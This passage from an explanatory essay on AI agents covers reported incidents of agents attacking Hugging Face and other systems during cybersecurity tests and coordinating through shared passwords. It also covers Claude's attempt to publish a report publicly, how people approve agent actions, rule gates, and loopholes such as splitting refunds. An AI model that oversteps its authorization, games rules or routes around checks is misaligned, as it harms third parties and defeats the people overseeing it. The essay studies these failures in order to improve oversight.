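Agents don't respond to every difficult task this way. The agents that did open-ended research for Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues also had internet access but showed no significant reward hacking. They were working on a question with no known answer rather than a puzzle with a pass mark they couldn't reach.

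### From the tests to ordinary use

Most of this misbehaviour happened under conditions that are not available to the public. OpenAI later measured how often a model attacked its surroundings while working on ExploitGym, and found that ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and controls could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. It also found that the monitoring it already had would have alerted its staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. OpenAI made these measurements itself, after the event, but the direction of the results is believable.

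A hundredfold drop still leaves some risk when companies run far more agents in ordinary use than in tests. The protection also depends on the company that runs the model. OpenAI expects other models, including open ones, to have comparable abilities soon. Users can often remove the safeguards from open models, so a test with the filters off gives a fair picture of what such a model can do for an attacker.

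The espionage campaign shows that people can misuse a model with its filters on, and it was probably not the last of its kind. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Engadget reports that some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions were down for days after one such attack. "AI-assisted" can mean anything from drafting an email to running the whole operation, so these attacks are evidence of misuse but only weak evidence of what agents can do alone.

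### How sceptics have read the incidents

LeCun's explanation, that the agents were obedient and the sandboxes badly built, is half right. OpenAI's sandboxes did leak, and AISI had left internet access open. The agents also pursued the score that people had set up, but they did so by means that people had ruled out. The instructions for ExploitGym allowed them to use only one particular weakness, and some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote beforehand that the attack was probably unauthorised.

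The security expert Bruce Schneier calls this "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). Genies in stories grant wishes in ways the wisher never wanted, and the comparison fits these cases better than the idea of a machine with its own ambitions. An agent can behave this way without being bad at planning, since a better planner would find more ways to do what it was asked.

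Newport's doubts about models' written reasoning apply to the agents' remarks about ethics or about being a "swarm". The evidence that they coordinated is stronger, because the agents sent each other over 70,000 messages and files and acted on them. For example, one agent posted a password, and hundreds of others joined the attack that followed.

Kambhampati's account of coding agents, in which ordinary software guides the model and checks its output, also extends to break-ins. There, the attacked computers checked the agents' attempts, for free and within seconds. If this is how the agents succeeded, the retrieval view is consistent with all of these cases, but it can't be used to predict that they wouldn't happen. The view still predicts failure where feedback was missing, as when Claude misjudged what it had found in the espionage campaign and OpenAI's agents spent days on a scorer that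 wasn't there.

The missed warnings at OpenAI support Marcus's and LeCun's view that bad engineering was to blame. But better engineering protects people only if someone watches the agents and understands their behavior, and at OpenAI the warning signs were present for six weeks before the attack.

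## Who or what can check agents at the scale they now work?

Kambhampati's group advises against relying on a language model's answer until a person or a sound program has certified it, and designed LLM-Modulo to put this into practice. The advice works when a competent judge has time to check every answer. Agents now write code and propose actions faster than people can read them, so it matters what human reviewers actually do and which judgements a program can make instead.

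### Reviewing what agents write

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues can review before accepting them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the work of 802 of the company's developers and found that they reached the target after ten months.

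| Measure | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 (2.09 times as many) |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer commented | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI reviewer checked | 19% | 84% |
| Share that the company accepted | 91% | 85% |

The company's pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level. Reviewers commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the share that no human reviewed still rose from 11% to 32%. As a result, about nine times as many pull requests got no human review.

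Quality didn't visibly suffer. The acceptance rate fell only slightly, and developers didn't revert (undo) a larger share of the changes. If human reviewers had been catching many serious faults, we might expect more reverts once they were reviewing less. But the AI reviewers may have caught those faults instead, or the faults may take years to surface. He and colleagues conclude only that quality didn't drop suddenly, since reverts miss many defects. The acceptance rate is even weaker evidence, because a lenient reviewer accepts more.

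This was one company with an unlimited budget for AI tools. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations with AI projects, where people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for AI-assisted pull requests, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. For people who run fleets of agents, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, to below 30%. Agents therefore explain only part of the shortfall. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without any explicit review.

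### Approving what agents do

Many agents ask a person for permission before they run a command or change a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that people are careless.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each tester's coding session, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier, a model that judges each action before it runs, blocked the command in 937 of the same 1,053 cases (89%).

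The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so using both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. If the testers' misses had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116, so people seem to overlook the hard cases too.

Anthropic sells the product, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Developers might check commands that could destroy their own work more carefully, but they might also be in more of a hurry.

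People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on every action blocked about 60% of those seven. They faced far fewer requests than in a coding session, the screen described each action's consequences in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were bad. In ordinary use bad actions are rare, which makes it hard to stay alert for them.

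Yan also let some participants set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This group blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put the decision off until the agent acted, and then they usually said yes. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead.

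*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that software developers who keep approving an agent's actions may be doing so out of fatigue and pressure to deliver, not growing trust. Some people stop looking altogether, and The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even new users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions.

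### Why a reviewer who can't judge adds nothing

Suppose 1 in 100 of an agent's proposed actions is harmful, and a reviewer approves 97% of actions at random. On average, 1 in 100 of the approved actions is still harmful, so the review reduces the number of actions without making them safer. Approval makes an action more likely to be safe only if the reviewer approves harmless actions at a higher rate than harmful ones.

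The testers' refusals were slightly informative. By the earlier arithmetic for weak checks, a person who approves every safe action and 86% of harmful ones lowers the share of harmful actions from 1% to about 0.9%. The classifier would lower it to about 0.1% if it also passed every safe action.

Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic, did well because his questioner knew the answer and unintentionally cued him. A reviewer who neither knows the answer nor can find it out can't guide an agent to it. The reviewer's approval can even make matters worse, because colleagues may assume the work has been checked and look at it less carefully.

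Reviewers often don't know what they are approving because the screen shows them too little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that inadequate human review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. In 80 of them the user had switched approval to automatic, and in 31 the request was uninformative. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it also approves everything in that script.

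Giving people better information and fewer approval requests can help them check agents. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans its agent shows them before starting, compared with 3% of single approval requests. This suggests that users read the plans, but it doesn't show that they would spot a dangerous one, because they may reject a plan just because they would have done the job differently.

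### Rules that test an action before it runs

A gate is a small program that sits between an agent and its tools and checks proposed actions without getting tired. It takes the action and the current state of the database, and returns "allow" or "reject" according to a fixed rule, without using a language model.

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested gates on a simulated airline's customer service. The agent had a written policy to follow, but its tools carried out any properly formed request, even one that broke the policy. In 78% of the failures of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, the database ended up wrong and no tool had reported an error, so the agent had no feedback to learn from.

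Four gates raised the share of tasks the model completed correctly from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain. With the gates, the chance of succeeding at a task five times in a row rose from 8% to 26%. The researchers also checked whether each gate was right to step in.

| What the gate blocks | Times it blocked | Rightly | Wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
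| Cancelling a booking that isn't eligible | 161 | 161 | 0 |
| Changing a record the agent hasn't read | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| Charging wrongly for bags, or removing them against the rules | 42 | 2 | 40 |
| Changing the number of passengers | 9 | 9 | 0 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the cancellation gate. The baggage gate was just as predictable, but it was wrong 95% of the time. A fixed rule is easy to audit because it always gives the same result for the same case, but someone still has to do the audit.

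In one task, the customer lied to get a cancellation. The gate checked the database instead of relying on the customer's story, so the gated agent got it right in all 16 attempts, while agents without the gate did so at most once. But a gate can't make the agent find a permitted way to finish. In another task, the agent kept getting the same rejection and never completed the job.

A language model can write some of the gates. *NOMOS* (2026) had a model turn a written policy into fixed rules once, and the rules then ran without one. Agents completed 47.6% of airline tasks under these rules, and 47.2% when a language model instead read the conversation and judged each change. Using the model as judge took 74% longer.

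Blocking individual unsafe actions may not be enough for an agent to complete a task safely and correctly. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of ways to specify, verify and enforce what agents may do. In one study, a system blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is one result, and the review rates the evidence for most of the field's main claims as very weak.

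### A rule can hold while its purpose fails

Suppose a shop wants a manager to approve any large refund, so it installs a check that rejects refunds above $100 unless a manager has signed. A customer asks for $270 back on a television, and the agent pays out three refunds of $90. Each payment obeys the rule, so no manager sees the case.

The shop could limit the total per customer per month instead. That would stop the three payments, but it would also stop an honest customer from getting full refunds on two faulty $80 kettles. A limit per order would avoid that problem, but an agent could get around it by paying the rest as store credit. Somebody has to think of each loophole before the agent finds it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) addresses cases like this, where permitted steps add up to something forbidden, and proposes approval screens that show the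 combined effect of the earlier steps.

A formal proof like those in *LeanPlan* doesn't solve the problem. It could establish that the shop's software never pays more than $100 in one unsigned refund, whatever the customer asks for, but the customer would still have the $270.

Writing a rule down correctly is hard for language models too. On one test that Dantas and colleagues report, only 25% to 34% of models' translations from English into PDDL kept the intended meaning.

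Even with the right rule, a program can check only the facts it has. In *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning*, İşcan (2026) had a small language model read engineering requirements and choose which sensor reading a machine should use, and with which sign. A reversed sign can make a heater warm a room that is already too hot. A fixed program released a plan only if the choice followed from the written requirement. On 22 tasks with no answer, the model invented a plan 21 times, and the program rejected all 21. But when the text left a fact open, the program accepted the user's answer. İşcan gave it wrong answers, and it released the resulting plan in 169 of 431 cases.

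For many jobs, nobody can write down the part of the rule that matters most. Reddy and colleagues exclude policies that need legal interpretation or human judgement. The table gives examples of how much a program could check.

| Task | What a program can check | What it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Handling a complaint | Amount, date, signature | Whether this customer deserves an exception |
| Writing to a client | The address, and whether the file contains passwords | Whether the letter misleads |
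| Adding a feature | Tests and proofs | Whether users needed it |
| Doing research | Whether the figures match the data | Whether the question was worth asking |

In each case the program can still catch some faults, which leaves the reviewer more time for the rest. But the reviewer needs to know the subject, and adding an approval button doesn't provide that knowledge.

### Worth having, and expensive

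Under the retrieval view, agents need checks because models guess, but checks would be worth having even if models reasoned perfectly. The airline customer's lie would mislead even a perfect reasoner that had no access to the booking record. An agent may also reason well towards something its user never wanted. When an upload to an internal drive failed at Anthropic, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead, and the classifier stopped it. That was a resourceful workaround, and a better planner would find more of them.

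The airline gates also seemed to help GPT-5.2, a stronger model with reasoning training. It completed 61.2% of the tasks without them and 71.6% with them, though the researchers didn't repeat this experiment.

Checks can slow useful work and sometimes spoil it. In a study by He and colleagues, pull requests with AI-written code took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance. Anthropic says business customers who replaced manual approval with the classifier produce about 25% more pull requests, although keen users may have been the first to switch. Gates are redundant where the tools already reject forbidden requests. When Reddy and colleagues added gates to a simulated shop of this kind, the success rate fell slightly, from 62.5% to 57.8%, mainly because one rule had a bug. İşcan's program was so strict that it could settle only 13 of the 96 answerable tasks without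 asking the user.

The classifier is a compromise that Kambhampati's group would not call a sound verifier. It missed 7% of the attacks that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, designed to fool it. But it is much better than a tired person and delays nobody. Anthropic still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to systems in use. That seems right, since people can judge a few important actions properly. *Let the Agent Do It?* adds a useful way to choose those actions, which is to show whether each one can be undone.

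### Limiting what agents do alone, or testing what they can do

Governments can't inspect every action either, so they need a rule for deciding which agents deserve attention. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Osogami estimates that training Llama 3.1 405B took about 4 × 10²⁵. That model failed nearly all the renamed Blocksworld problems, so training compute is a poor guide to planning ability. Osogami's objection to the threshold is that agents now gain much of their ability from computation they do while running.

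His alternative, a limit on how many actions an agent may take in a row without supervision, needs no theory of how the agent works. People can count actions, and the limit applies however capable the agent is. But an action is hard to define, since a single command can start a script with thousands of steps. A limit for each agent also doesn't constrain agents that share their work, as the ones that attacked Hugging Face did. And if a person's approval restarts the count, an agent could act almost freely under a supervisor who refuses only one in 20 dangerous commands.

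Ability-based rules depend on tests like those of the UK's AI Security Institute. These tests can reveal a danger before anyone uses the agent, and they address harm directly rather than through a proxy. But their results change with the tools and budget testers allow, and they go out of date, as the Institute's hardest test network did.

An average success rate isn't enough for either kind of rule. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose twelve measures under four headings: whether an agent behaves the same way each time (consistency), whether it copes with faults and rewording (robustness), whether it can predict when it is likely to fail (predictability), and how much harm its failures do (safety). They measure consistency of outcome by running every task several times. If p is the share of runs that succeed on a task, the task scores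 (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks.

Suppose two agents try ten tasks five times each, and both succeed 60% of the time. The first always solves the same six tasks and always fails the other four, so it scores 1 for consistency. The second solves every task three times out of five and scores 0.04. A company could safely give the first agent the six tasks it solves, but couldn't predict which of the second agent's attempts would succeed.

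An attacker would prefer the second agent, because within five attempts it solved all ten tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over two years on two sets of tasks. Accuracy rose a lot over that period, but reliability improved only a little. Recent models were better at estimating how often they succeed, but on one of the two sets they were no better at telling which of their answers were wrong, which is what a reviewer with limited time would most like to know. The researchers report safety separately because an average would hide rare disasters. They recommend stricter reliability requirements for agents that do more on their own, since an agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks can be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works alone. The recommendation doesn't depend on the study's numbers, which come from only two sets of tasks.

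It seems sensible to combine the approaches, using tests of what an agent can do with the best available tools to decide what it may access, and its measured reliability to decide how long it may work unwatched.

Believing that a model "only retrieves" doesn't help with either decision. If the description is right, it fits both GPT-4, which could barely plan when problems used unfamiliar names, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which planned well on such problems. A law that exempted models that only retrieve would therefore have exempted both. Researchers still disagree about which models fit the description, and a regulator can't wait for them to settle it. Believing that a model can reason wouldn't be a good reason to drop the checks either, since accountants can reason and banks still ask for a second signature on large payments.
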